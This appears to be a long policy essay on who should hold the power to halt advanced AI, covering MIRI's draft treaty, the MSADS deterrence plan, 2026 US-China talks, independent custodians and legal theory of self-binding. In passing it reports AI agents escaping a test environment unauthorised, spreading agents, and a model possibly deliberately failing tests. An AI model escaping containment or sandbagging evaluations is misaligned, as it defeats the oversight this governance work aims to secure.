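Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to cause human extinction. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its governance research compares four possible paths for AI and gives the most detail on "Off Switch and Halt", a coordinated global stop to dangerous development. According to openparliament.ca, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that building an off-switch means being able to stop, and doesn't have to mean shutting down all AI development.

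The draft agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but let existing models keep running. Its main limits are on the number of calculations used to train a model.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The developer must report the run in advance and use approved methods, and American and Chinese inspectors must both consent in writing |
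| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ | Banned |

The upper limit is strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the frontier in 2025, took about three times as much.

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work, but either council member could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the director-general could tighten the limits alone, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

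Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Inspectors would check what the chips were doing, with help from cameras and measurements of power use. If they couldn't tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. The draft also allows for chips that the council could disable remotely, though Scher and colleagues think a secure version of such hardware might take two to five years to develop.

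A country that suspected another of cheating would first ask it for an explanation, due within five days. The council could then order an inspection, which the suspected country would have to allow within 24 hours. If the council found a breach, it could demand more monitoring, require the country to give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment involved. That member would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave the agreement with a year's notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment.

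### A switch that a minority of states can use

The proposed Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS) would give smaller states much more power. It extends an idea that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and compare to nuclear deterrence. In their account, rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate AI before it succeeded. MSADS would add an international organisation and give every participating country some means of stopping the others.

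The organisation would bring most of the world's frontier computing power into a few closely watched sites and oversee the development of advanced AI there. Member states would use the resulting models for approved purposes, and the organisation would monitor their use. Its model is the European Coal and Steel Community, which gave a fairly independent executive control over two industries that France and Germany had used to arm against each other. The Community was publicly proposed in May 1950 and began work in August 1952. Just over two years is fast for a treaty organisation but slow compared with the pace of AI development.

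MSADS has three ways to stop a system:

1. The organisation can cut off a member's access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power. More severe measures need more votes.
2. A minority of member states can switch off computing equipment remotely. The proposal suggests about 30 per cent of members, though the share could be higher.
3. A state with the means to do so can act alone, starting with sanctions or cyberattacks and ending, in an extreme case, with missiles. The data centres would be in remote places so that an attack would kill fewer people.

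The second method is meant to stop a majority of members from protecting a dangerous project by refusing to vote. The third protects everyone else if the organisation itself goes bad. This arrangement is a serious safeguard against capture, because no one could disable every check by taking over a single body. But it also lets many governments halt safe systems. In an organisation of 90 countries, the European Union's 27 members could use the 30 per cent rule on their own. They could threaten a halt to win a trade dispute, and if a restart needed the same minority's consent, they could also prolong the halt.

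The missiles are the least convincing part. The argument that they need not start a nuclear war relies partly on Ukraine, which has struck targets inside Russia without a nuclear response. But Ukraine and Russia were already at war. A French missile hitting an American data centre in peacetime would be a much greater shock, and the United States might have only minutes to guess what was coming next. MSADS leaves open whether the overall approach would do more good than harm.

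### Trust and chips

The MIRI draft assumes very little trust between Washington and Beijing. Each country would keep its own intelligence effort, put its own inspectors in the other's facilities and receive everything the technical body learned. But the draft assumes that both governments see superintelligence as a common danger, because either could paralyse the council if it changed its mind. MSADS needs less agreement between the two powers but much more trust in the central organisation, which would hold most of the world's best chips and models. States are supposed to trust this organisation because they could switch it off or destroy it.

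Both designs depend on chips being scarce and easy to find, which is broadly true today. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, though China is building its own supply chain. Intelligence agencies can spot a data centre with 100,000 chips from its size and power use. Scher and colleagues think they could probably find one with 10,000, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Governments have hidden much larger projects from their treaty partners. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and secretly ran a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

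Better training methods would gradually make the limits useless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² operations would achieve what takes 10²⁴ now, and 16 H100s could finish it in about a week. The draft therefore bans research that would make training more efficient. It would enforce the ban partly by interviewing researchers and tracking where they work.

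That looked more practical in 2025, when existing models didn't seem able to contribute much to AI research. They now do a growing share of it at the leading laboratories. Running an existing model, which the draft allows, could therefore produce some of the advances that the draft bans, and interviewing a researcher might not reveal them. MSADS handles this better because the organisation would monitor how people use models as well as how they train them, but that monitoring is far more intrusive.

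### Deadlock and domination

The four bodies differ most in who could prevent a stop.

| Body | Can it verify? | Can it order a stop? | Can it stop a system directly? | Who could block a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch's authority | Yes | Yes | At the plants it ran | No single state |
| IAEA | Yes | It can call on a state to correct a breach | No | Any permanent member of the Security Council, by vetoing enforcement |
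| MIRI's draft | Yes | Yes | If the chips allow it | The United States or China |
| MSADS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only a large majority, by declining to act |

Scher and colleagues compare their council to the IAEA's board, but the board has 35 members and decides by majority. Their council has two members and needs consensus, so each member has a veto. The draft is inconsistent about what happens when the two disagree. A large training run can't begin unless both countries' inspectors approve, so a disagreement prevents it. Once the run has started, the technical body can order a pause, but either country can veto the order. If an American model began to behave alarmingly halfway through training, Washington could keep the run going. It could also block an inspection on its own territory, and presumably any decision to disable its chips.

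One fix would be to make the chips depend on a licence that both countries must renew. A disagreement would then stop the chips instead of leaving them on. But either government could shut down the other's AI industry by refusing to sign, which would harm hospitals and banks as well as laboratories. Neither seems likely to accept that. A narrower version might be possible, in which both governments must renew their consent every week for a training run but not for models already in use. This would extend the draft's approval rule beyond the start of a run to the period when most of the evidence about a new model appears.

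The two vetoes protect only the United States and China. If those two agreed, they could disable chips in France or India without either having a vote. They could also amend the agreement for everyone. Other governments could suggest changes and attend a conference every three years, and the council could invite some of them to its discussions. They would still have a strong reason to join, because countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips from members. Taiwan and the Netherlands might be able to bargain for more, since everyone needs what TSMC and ASML make, but most countries have nothing comparable to offer.

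The draft also lets the strongest states judge their own use of force. Any member may attack a suspected project, but few countries could successfully attack one in the United States or China. The council reviews each attack afterwards, and either country, as a council member, could block a finding against itself. In practice, the two powers would enforce this rule against everyone else.

MSADS is fairer because small states would share control of the remote switch, and the organisation could eventually divide computing power partly by population and need. This makes the proposal attractive to countries that are behind in AI and unattractive to the United States, which would give up the most. To overcome this resistance, MSADS proposes that countries such as France and Britain put pressure on the leading AI countries by announcing in advance that they might intervene. But this pressure could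 easily persuade Washington to protect its data centres better instead of sharing them.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in May 2026 and agreed to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). When Xi visited Washington that September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy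 note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish basic safety rules, but that the United States had tightened its limits on AI chip exports to China just before the meeting. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests that they remained far apart. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the day after the meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*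 (2026) adds that neither side has explained how this will work.

None of this gives anyone the power to verify, order or carry out a halt. The two governments have announced no inspections, no limits on training and no common body. Even the promise about military decisions does not provide that power, since an officer who must approve each strike may have no means of switching off the model that recommends it.

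The incident channel is still worth having. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese ministry by accident, a quick call might persuade Beijing that it wasn't under attack. But the channel helps only if somebody answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Regular practice calls would show whether the new channel works, and would cost almost nothing.

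A shared switch will need much more political support than either government has shown so far. Scher and colleagues accept this and propose building up to their agreement in stages, starting with measures to increase transparency and confidence. That seems the right order, because the two countries could exchange lists of their largest data centres without giving up any control over them, and each could check the other's list against its own satellite images.

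### Agents at night, a doubtful model and a political deal

No council of states could vote quickly enough to stop agents that spread in minutes. The shortest deadlines in MIRI's draft are 24 hours to admit inspectors and 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint. The draft also mainly covers training, and agents that are spreading have already been trained. It would still help somewhat, because every large group of chips would have a known location and operator. The organisation in MSADS could do better, because its own staff could cut off agents running in its data centres without asking the members. For systems elsewhere, a council should probably leave the first halt to companies and national governments, and focus on making sure that no country mistakes the accident for an attack.

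A council is most useful when a model might be dangerous and halting it would be expensive. Companies and governments both hesitate to halt because a rival might carry on, and a shared halt removes that excuse. MIRI's approval rule also puts the burden on the developer, since a large run can't start while either country's inspectors have doubts. But Chinese inspectors would gain from exaggerating the dangers of an American model, and American inspectors would gain from exaggerating those of a Chinese one. Fear of retaliation might keep both fairly honest. If it didn't, each country would block the other's projects until one left the agreement.

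A council would give only limited protection against politically motivated halts. Requiring a second government's consent would stop one state from using the council's switch for its own purposes. It wouldn't have prevented the American order against Anthropic in June 2026, because each state would still control the companies on its own territory. A council could also make a new kind of abuse possible. The United States and China might agree to halt a promising European or Indian developer, call it a safety measure, and share the market. Under MIRI's draft, only states can raise a dispute, and the two states that made the deal would decide it.

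## The case for a custodian that is neither a state nor a company

A council of states can't stop its strongest members from agreeing to shut down a foreign competitor, because every seat belongs to a government. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust are legally separate from both states and companies, but each oversees a single developer and learns most of what it knows from that developer. Some people therefore want to give the key to an outside body with no ties to either side. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

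1. Whoever holds the key must be willing to stop a system when stopping is costly.
2. Companies have a stake in keeping their systems running.
3. States have a stake in using the systems, and in using the switch against their opponents.
4. A body with neither stake can be competent, funded and obeyed.
5. Therefore such a body should hold the key.

The conclusion goes further than the premises support. They are a reason to let an outside body stop a system over the developer's objection, and perhaps decide when it restarts, but not to take away the developer's own switch, which is the fastest one in an emergency.

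### Too reluctant or too willing

The first premise leaves out the danger of a holder who stops systems too readily. Suppose a halt would cost $2 billion and the disaster it might prevent would do $100 billion of damage. Someone who counted every loss equally would halt the system once the chance of disaster passed 2 per cent. A company that bore the whole cost of the halt, but would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion in damages, has a financial reason to wait until the chance reaches 10 per cent. A custodian that took all the blame for a disaster, but bore only a tenth of the cost of a halt, would act at 0.2 per cent. Removing the company's stake doesn't produce good judgement by itself, so the custodian also needs a reason to avoid wrongful stops, such as the risk of publicly losing an appeal.

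Plenty of evidence supports the second premise. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's chief scientist explained that one company's promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But companies also have a stake in avoiding disasters, and OpenAI paused its own work twice in 2026, so the premise describes a bias against halting that grows with the cost of the halt.

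The same essay illustrates both parts of the third premise. The US military used Anthropic's model in operations in Venezuela and Iran, and Gabon suspended Facebook and TikTok, citing false information and cyberbullying. The premise is weaker for a small country with no AI industry and modest armed forces. Such a country might be a fairly disinterested holder, but it would struggle to refuse a demand from a large country.

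### Proposals for an independent holder

In 2017 Mudassir Azeemi, then at Wells Fargo, asked a conference panel who should have the master key if AI ever threatened humanity. He suggested "a neutral council of moral figures" such as Mother Teresa or Abdul Sattar Edhi, who built Pakistan's largest volunteer ambulance service. People chuckled, and one panellist steered the discussion back to more immediate concerns. Azeemi repeated the suggestion in 2024 in the Friday Times article *Who Should Hold The 'Master Key' To AI?*, but he didn't say how anyone would appoint or pay the council, or what it could order.

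Both of his examples were dead by 2017. A council of admired people has to replace members who die, and nobody has a reliable procedure for finding another person like Edhi. Moral courage would help the council order an expensive halt, but not tell whether a model was deliberately failing a test.

Other proposals are only slightly more developed. Rafael Sarim Oezdemir, an executive at the retailer EZContacts, told TechRound that the holder should be a purpose-built international authority with expertise, enforcement powers and no financial interest. He rules out governments and dismisses industry consortia as lobbying groups. The *Just Security* essay proposes several independent boards and watchdogs instead of one body. Companies would accept binding decisions from overseers they don't appoint, and an industry-wide fund would finance the oversight. The essay doesn't specify who could halt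 a model.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, has described a technical mechanism without designing an institution to run it. BitDegree's *Vitalik Buterin Proposes Global Limits to Halt Superintelligent AI Danger* reports his January 2025 suggestion that the world might need to cut industrial computing power by up to 99 per cent for a year or two. Under his scheme, large AI machines would need three new signatures from international bodies each week to keep running, with at least one signer independent of any military. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the signers could stop all of them or none.

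The most detailed plan is the supervisor that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose.

| Question | Their answer |
|---|---|
| Where does the supervisor work? | Inside each laboratory, with an employee's access |
| What can it stop? | Training above a set amount of computing, releasing a model above a set level of ability, and allowing agents to operate outside a test environment |
| What happens to a concern before a stop? | It goes to a named senior person, then the laboratory's board, then an independent body, with a time limit at each step |
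| Who pays? | A fund that all participating laboratories contribute to |
| Who can't dismiss the person holding the stop? | The laboratory |
| What makes the stop binding? | A contract at first, and later a law |

The independent body would have five to seven members serving three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. No laboratory or investor under scrutiny would get a seat. The body would close after two years if no laboratory or fund had taken part.

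The design is concrete, but it has gaps. The plan lets the independent body extend an emergency stop beyond its first short period, but the body's term sheet describes its power as "not to stop". The list of stoppable actions also needs better wording. It covers a decision to allow agents out of their test environment, but OpenAI's agents got out in July without anyone allowing it, and a company's lawyers could argue that the list doesn't cover such an escape. Rosenbacke and colleagues present the design as a later stage. For now, they ask laboratories only to publish who can say no. They disclose that three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

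### Putting a key in an outsider's hands

A contract is the quickest way to give an outsider a kill switch. The developer promises to halt a system when the custodian tells it to, and to leave the system off until the custodian agrees to restart it. But if the developer breaks the promise, the custodian has to go to court to enforce it.

Lenders have a way around this problem. When a company borrows against its bank account, the bank can promise to follow the lender's instructions about the money without asking the borrower again. A cloud provider could likewise promise to cut off a developer's servers on the custodian's order. The provider would want protection from lawsuits by the developer, and the developer could grant it in the same agreement.

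Contracts can work for a long time without a law behind them if the members need the arrangement. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the New York clearing house, which examined its member banks when rumours spread and suspended or expelled those that failed. Expulsion hurt because banks used the clearing house to settle payments with one another. A developer has no comparable daily need for a custodian, so it could leave. Rosenbacke and colleagues want insurers, investors, cloud providers and customers to insist on supervision, which would give developers a reason to stay.

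In escrow, a neutral agent keeps something and hands it over when a stated condition is met. Software customers use it to get a supplier's source code if the supplier goes bankrupt. A developer could deposit a shutdown credential, which the agent would release to the custodian if the developer missed, say, two monthly safety reports. Escrow suits conditions that anybody can check, because the agent follows instructions and doesn't judge whether a model is dangerous. If the two sides disagree about whether the condition has been met, a cautious agent will keep the credential and ask a court to decide.

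A company can also issue a special share, which carries a veto over named decisions and often no dividend. The news agency Reuters issued one when it listed in 1984, and its trustees could use it to outvote all other shareholders and prevent a single owner from taking control. In 2007 the trustees agreed to let the Thomson family's holding company acquire a majority of the merged company, Thomson Reuters. They may have been right that its promises would protect the news service, but they waived the rule when a serious buyer appeared. An AI developer could issue a share whose holder must consent before the company restarts a halted model. Delaware amended its company law in 2024 to let corporations give stockholders consent rights of this kind by contract. The veto would bind only the company that issued the share, so the agreement would also have to stop the developer from moving the model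 to another company.

A statute could bind developers that refuse to sign anything. Congress did something similar after the Enron scandal, when it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit corporation that inspects auditors and can bar them from auditing listed companies. A compulsory levy pays for it. It is formally private, but the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members, and in 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission must be able to dismiss them at will. The commission removed the board's chair in 2021. An American custodian with power over unwilling companies would probably end up under similar control.

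A treaty could recognise a custodian that no single legislature controls. Demetrius Floudas, an AI lawyer at Cambridge, told TechRound that the Digital Cooperation Organisation, an intergovernmental body, began preparing a binding treaty on AI risk in February 2026. States would still have to choose to give the kill switch to someone other than themselves.

### Arthur Andersen's best client

Arthur Andersen's wish to keep a large client was enough to make it sideline an internal critic of Enron's accounts. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and kept it. The next month, after Enron complained, Andersen stopped Carl Bass, a specialist who had criticised Enron's accounts, from advising on them.

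A pooled fund helps because no single laboratory can cut off the money. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also cap each contributor at 20 per cent of the independent body's income and secure two years of funding before it published its first judgement. The cap requires at least five contributors. If exactly five paid equal shares and one left, the other four would each provide 25 per cent, so the body would need to recruit another funder or shrink. Investors are also supposed to contribute, which makes the cap easier to meet, but investors in AI companies don't want a long halt either. A pool protects the custodian from pressure by one payer much better than from a preference that all the payers share, so an endowment or a compulsory levy would be safer.

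### The Red Cross and its hosts

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a private Swiss association founded in 1863. The Geneva Conventions give it the right to visit prisoners of war. Its governing assembly chooses its own members, all of them Swiss. A 1993 agreement with Switzerland protects its offices and archives, and international criminal courts do not compel its staff to testify. Governments tolerate its visits partly because it usually keeps what it sees confidential.

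The ICRC had fewer of these protections in October 1942, when its members considered a public appeal about the treatment of civilians in the war, including deportations. Most members had seemed to favour the appeal, but the committee dropped it after Philipp Etter, a member who was also president of Switzerland that year, argued against it. Members also feared losing access to prisoners. The ICRC has since described its response to the Holocaust as the greatest failure in its history. Switzerland could influence the decision without threatening the ICRC because a member of its government sat on the committee. An AI custodian should exclude serving officials, especially those of its host country.

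Governments also provide most of the ICRC's money. After donors reduced their aid, it announced in November 2025 that it would cut its 2026 budget by 17 per cent and lose about 2,900 jobs. Its treaty rights don't guarantee that states will respect them. When Israel stopped ICRC visits to Palestinian detainees in October 2023, the ICRC could ask for them to resume but could not force Israel to allow them.

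### ICANN before and after 2016

ICANN, the Californian nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names, has more practical power than the ICRC because networks rely on the list it maintains. From its early years it managed that list under a contract with the US Commerce Department, which had to authorise any changes. In 2005, after ICANN had provisionally accepted a new domain for pornography, .xxx, a Commerce official asked it to delay. Other governments also objected. ICANN rejected the domain, lost before an independent review panel in 2010, and approved it the following year. The United States got several years of delay without using its contractual power.

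The United States let the contract lapse on 1 October 2016, after insisting that no government or group of governments take over its role. ICANN's users gained powers over the board instead. Five groups, which represent network operators, domain businesses, national domain managers, ordinary users and governments, can together reject a budget or recall all the directors. A recall normally needs the support of four groups, with no more than one objecting. This protects the board from a single hostile group, but any two groups can keep a bad board in place by withholding support. The groups did not recall the board in the first nine years. An AI custodian could copy this arrangement by giving such powers over its board to developers, hospitals, researchers and other groups that depend on AI.

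In February 2022, days after Russia's invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's national domains. ICANN refused, saying that its job was to keep the internet working and that it had to stay neutral. This refusal is the best precedent for an independent custodian, although the request didn't come from the government that could most easily have punished ICANN.

ICANN's home state still has influence over it. In April 2020 California's attorney general urged ICANN to block the sale of the .org registry to a private equity firm, and ICANN blocked it two weeks later. Many charities had also opposed the sale, so the decision may well have been right. The end of ICANN's contract with the US government removed that government's formal control, but ICANN is still subject to American law, including sanctions, and still gets most of its income from fees paid by businesses that sell domain names.

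### SWIFT and the price of disobedience

SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative owned by its member banks, carries the messages banks use to make international payments. Cutting a bank off from SWIFT is about as close as finance comes to a kill switch. SWIFT describes itself as neutral, but it disconnected Iranian banks in March 2012 and several large Russian banks ten years later, both times because European Union law required it.

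SWIFT's behaviour in 2018 is more troubling. The United States had restored sanctions on Iran. The European Union opposed them, and in August it extended its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. SWIFT, a European company, still suspended some Iranian banks in November, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system. In substance, it had obeyed Washington over its own authorities. Its members needed access to dollars, which gave the United States more power over SWIFT than the country where it was based had.

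### The Criminal Court's suppliers

The International Criminal Court in The Hague has 125 member states, and its judges decide cases without their permission. In 2024 it issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions on its prosecutor, Karim Khan. The Associated Press reported that Khan then lost access to his Microsoft email account, but Microsoft denied having stopped its services to the court. Anyone who helps a sanctioned person risks up to twenty years in an American prison. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* describes how fear of this penalty can lead companies to withdraw services they are still allowed to provide.

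The same article describes the court's dependence on American suppliers. The court's prosecutors had a five-year, $2.5 million contract with a Chicago company to manage evidence, and staff began backing up evidence in case Microsoft withdrew its services. In October 2025, the court announced that it would move to openDesk, German open-source office software. Herman von Hebel, a former head of its administration, said nobody had discussed suppliers' nationality when he took office in 2013.

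On 9 October 2026 the United States extended the sanctions to the whole court. *'Piece by piece': Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* (Quell, 2026) reports that the measures cut it off from American banks, technology companies and dollars. OFAC's *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026) lists four temporary or limited exemptions that the US Treasury issued, including one for certain telecommunications and business software. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) adds that another allows, for 180 days, the activities needed to keep the court running. The court itself now depends on a kind of renewable authorisation from the US Treasury.

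That permission runs out on 7 April 2027. *Regret Is Not a Defence* (Jimenez Martinez, 2026) notes that the State Department has presented the interval as time for member states to address American concerns. The pressure seems to be having some effect. Members had no concrete plan to amend the court's statute when they met at the end of November, but *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reports that several diplomats said privately that they could clarify the court's power to prosecute sitting leaders of non-member states. The Netherlands, which hosts the court, has discussed using the EU blocking statute to keep European suppliers working, but the court would be unwise to rely on that statute after SWIFT's response in 2018.

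This is the best evidence against the fourth premise. The court has expert staff, an assessed budget and public support from many wealthy governments, yet one powerful non-member can threaten its ability to operate by frightening its suppliers. An AI custodian would be at least as exposed, because it would need large amounts of computing power to test models, and American companies sell most of it. It could spread its staff, bank accounts and data among several countries, and keep spare equipment for signing orders. Those precautions would probably keep it running through a few months of sanctions, but they wouldn't force an American developer to obey it against the US government's wishes.

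The ICRC can operate in hostile countries partly because it can't order them to do anything, and SWIFT has mostly done what powerful governments require. A custodian with real power to stop valuable systems would attract the sort of pressure the court now faces. Its neutrality would give it a fair claim to be obeyed, but it would also need some governments willing to lose money defending it.

### Legitimacy, expertise and practice

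Critics can fairly ask why a few unelected people should be able to shut down a system that millions use. Good character isn't a sufficient answer, because people disagree about who has it. A narrower mandate would help more, such as a power to order only short halts unless a court extended them. Users harmed by a halt and people at risk from a system the custodian left running should both be able to challenge the custodian's decision. In TechRound, the entrepreneur Ryoji Morii raises the opposite worry, that a shutdown power spread among too many people becomes useless when it is needed.

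The people best able to judge a frontier model usually work for a developer, used to, or hope to. Hiring fifty of them at $1 million a year each would use up the $50 million annual budget assumed earlier for a trust's custodian, leaving nothing for computers. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest fixed terms, declared interests and a waiting period before anyone moves between the supervisor's team and the laboratory's payroll. They admit that these rules only make the dependence smaller and easier to see. A long waiting period might also put off good candidates, since researchers who can't return to industry for two years will want to be paid for that time.

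A custodian would find it harder to get information than to hire experts. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026), which mostly argues for giving more control to organisations that use AI, concedes that a developer may see a jump in a model's abilities, or signs of misuse, that no customer could observe in time. An outside custodian would have the same problem unless it worked inside the company. It could require reports before renewing each licence, so that a developer that did not report would lose permission to run the model. This would not prevent false or carelessly incomplete reports. The custodian would also need a confidential line for employees and another for outsiders, such as the victim of an attack.

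Long disuse can make the power to stop an AI worthless even when its holder is honest and well informed. A halt is hardest to order when nobody has tried the switch for ten years and no one remembers what else it will turn off. Rosenbacke and colleagues would count a stop as real only if someone had used it or tested it under independent observation. The supervisor they propose would also have to record its decisions not to act, so that reviewers could find the warnings it let pass. Regular drills on less important systems would keep the staff in practice and reveal broken contacts. Each drill burdens the developer, so the contract should fix their number.

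### The custodian under pressure

In the fast incident, an independent custodian with a duty officer and agreements with cloud providers could send one order to several companies. No developer can do that for its rivals' systems. But someone would have to alert the custodian and persuade it that the danger is real, so the developer's own automatic halt should still come first. A supervisor inside the laboratory would be faster than an outside council, and could have ended OpenAI's evaluation on 27 June if its contract had clearly covered agents that nobody had let out.

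The case for an independent custodian is strongest when a model might be dangerous and a halt would cost billions, because the custodian would lose no revenue by halting the model and gain no military advantage by keeping it running. It can spend weeks on its own tests. But the developer could withdraw from the contract once the halt became expensive, so any halt already in force should continue for, say, a year after withdrawal. Staff might still leave for a laboratory that had never signed. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have the binding stops take effect only once a set number of laboratories had joined, which would make leaving less attractive but not prevent it.

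Officials who want to halt a disfavoured developer's model could bypass this custodian as easily as a foundation or a trust, but a trusted outside body could make their order harder to defend. In June 2026, it could have repeated Amazon's technique on other companies' models and published the comparison within days, so the public wouldn't have had to rely on Anthropic's tests of its own product. A custodian would have more power against officials who wanted to keep a dangerous system running, because it could refuse to sign the next licence, though it should then expect the treatment the Criminal Court is getting.

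Officials might also try to make the custodian use its own key against one company. Buterin's shared signatures would prevent that, because withholding them would stop every other company's machines too, including those the government relies on. But the custodian would then be unable to stop a single dangerous model without stopping everything else.

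## Can a custodian be bound by the rules it protects?

A custodian that can switch off other people's AI systems needs rules of its own. It may be legally subject to those rules without anyone being able to enforce them. The rules may also cover its council members but not the AI systems they use, in which case the custodian's own AI could be the one system that nobody else can stop.

### Hobbes and Austin against self-binding

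Thomas Hobbes argued in "Of Civil Laws", a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), that a sovereign is not subject to his own laws because he can repeal any law that troubles him. Hobbes wrote that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound", since someone who can be free whenever he likes is free already.

The argument applies to committees as well as kings. Suppose a custodian's charter forbids halts longer than three days, but a majority of its council can amend the charter at any meeting. A majority that wants a ten-day halt only has to change the rule before ordering the halt. OpenAI has the same freedom over the safety frameworks that it writes and revises itself.

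The English jurist John Austin, in *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), reached a similar conclusion from the definition of a sovereign. If a government had legal duties to its subjects, someone else would have to impose them and would therefore be the real sovereign. Austin allowed that public opinion can give a sovereign moral duties, and that individual members of a sovereign body can have legal duties to the whole. On this view, a council could punish one member for taking a bribe, but no law could restrain the whole council acting together.

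Most custodians would not be sovereign in Austin's sense. A Swiss foundation or a Delaware trust answers to courts and a legislature, which can restrict it without paradox because they stand above it. But people who want a custodian that no state controls are asking for something close to Austin's sovereign, so they need an answer to his argument.

### Hart's reply

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought this argument misunderstood what a legal limit is. In *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagines a king called Rex whose word is law. Everyone accepts one exception, that any law allowing imprisonment without trial is void. If Rex tries to make such a law anyway, he fails, much as someone who signs a will without the required witnesses fails to make a valid one. He disobeys nobody and breaks no duty.

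Hart calls this kind of limit a disability, which differs from a duty. A cyclist who breaks a duty by riding on the pavement has still ridden on the pavement, whereas a law that Rex has no power to make is not a law. The disability is part of the rule that gives Rex his power, so he can remove it only if that rule also lets him change it. This is true even if Hobbes is right that people can release themselves from duties they owe only to themselves.

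Hart adds that nobody can identify the sovereign without such rules. Austin said that in a democracy the electorate is sovereign, but then most of society would be in the habit of obeying itself. We need rules about who may vote and what counts as an election to tell when people are acting as the electorate and when they are acting privately. Similarly, if all five members of a council agree over dinner that a model should stop, they haven't issued an order, because they act as the council only when they follow its rules on notice, voting and signatures.

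This suggests that a practical way to restrain a custodian is to ensure that the people who receive its orders can recognise invalid ones and ignore them. A cloud company's software could check that enough members have signed an order, that the order is only for a halt, and that it has an end date. The software would reject any order that failed one of these checks.

But a void order is harmless only if people treat it as void. Hart notes that some limits in the Swiss constitution are "merely political", because the courts can't strike down a federal statute that breaks them. An engineer who is afraid of the council, or who can't reach a lawyer at night, might obey an order that the charter makes void.

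### Ross's puzzle about amendment

A council that can rewrite the rule defining its powers can remove its own disabilities. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross doubted that this was logically possible if the rule also governs its own amendment. Suber, in *Self-Application*, sets out Ross's puzzle as a short deduction. For a council of five, it would go like this:

1. A change to the charter is valid if, and only if, four members approve it.
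2. Four members have approved a new rule, under which a change is valid if, and only if, three members approve it.
3. Therefore the new rule is valid.

A change with exactly three votes is invalid under the rule in line 1 but allowed under the new rule that line 3 declares valid. The conclusion contradicts a premise, so the deduction fails and the new rule never becomes law. If Ross is right, nobody can lawfully make an important change to the highest amendment clause in a legal system.

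Ross also objected that a clause can't meaningfully refer to itself. According to Clark's *Self-Amendment Paradox*, Ross extended this objection to partial self-reference, which arises because an amendment clause is part of the constitution it governs. Hart had a good reply. A clause that protects a whole section, including itself, also refers to the rest of the section, which is enough to give it a definite meaning.

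The common answer to the contradiction is that the two rules apply at different times. *Three Kinds of Logical Indeterminacy in the Law* (Ratti, 2019) discusses Eugenio Bulygin's version, which treats the constitution before and after the change as two separate sets of rules. Suber replies that the new rule still gets its authority from the old one, through the same deduction that fails. Ratti points out that Bulygin also assumes the new rule replaces the old, which is true only if the amendment repeals the old rule or the legal system prefers later rules to earlier ones.

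Ratti finds a dilemma in whether a constitution's amendment clause applies to itself. If it doesn't, nothing authorises a change to the clause, and any change breaks the continuity of the legal order. If it does, the amending body gains a second and much larger power to decide what will count as valid law from then on. One way to preserve continuity is to assume an unwritten rule above the constitution that requires people to follow each amendment clause until somebody replaces it by the method it lays down.

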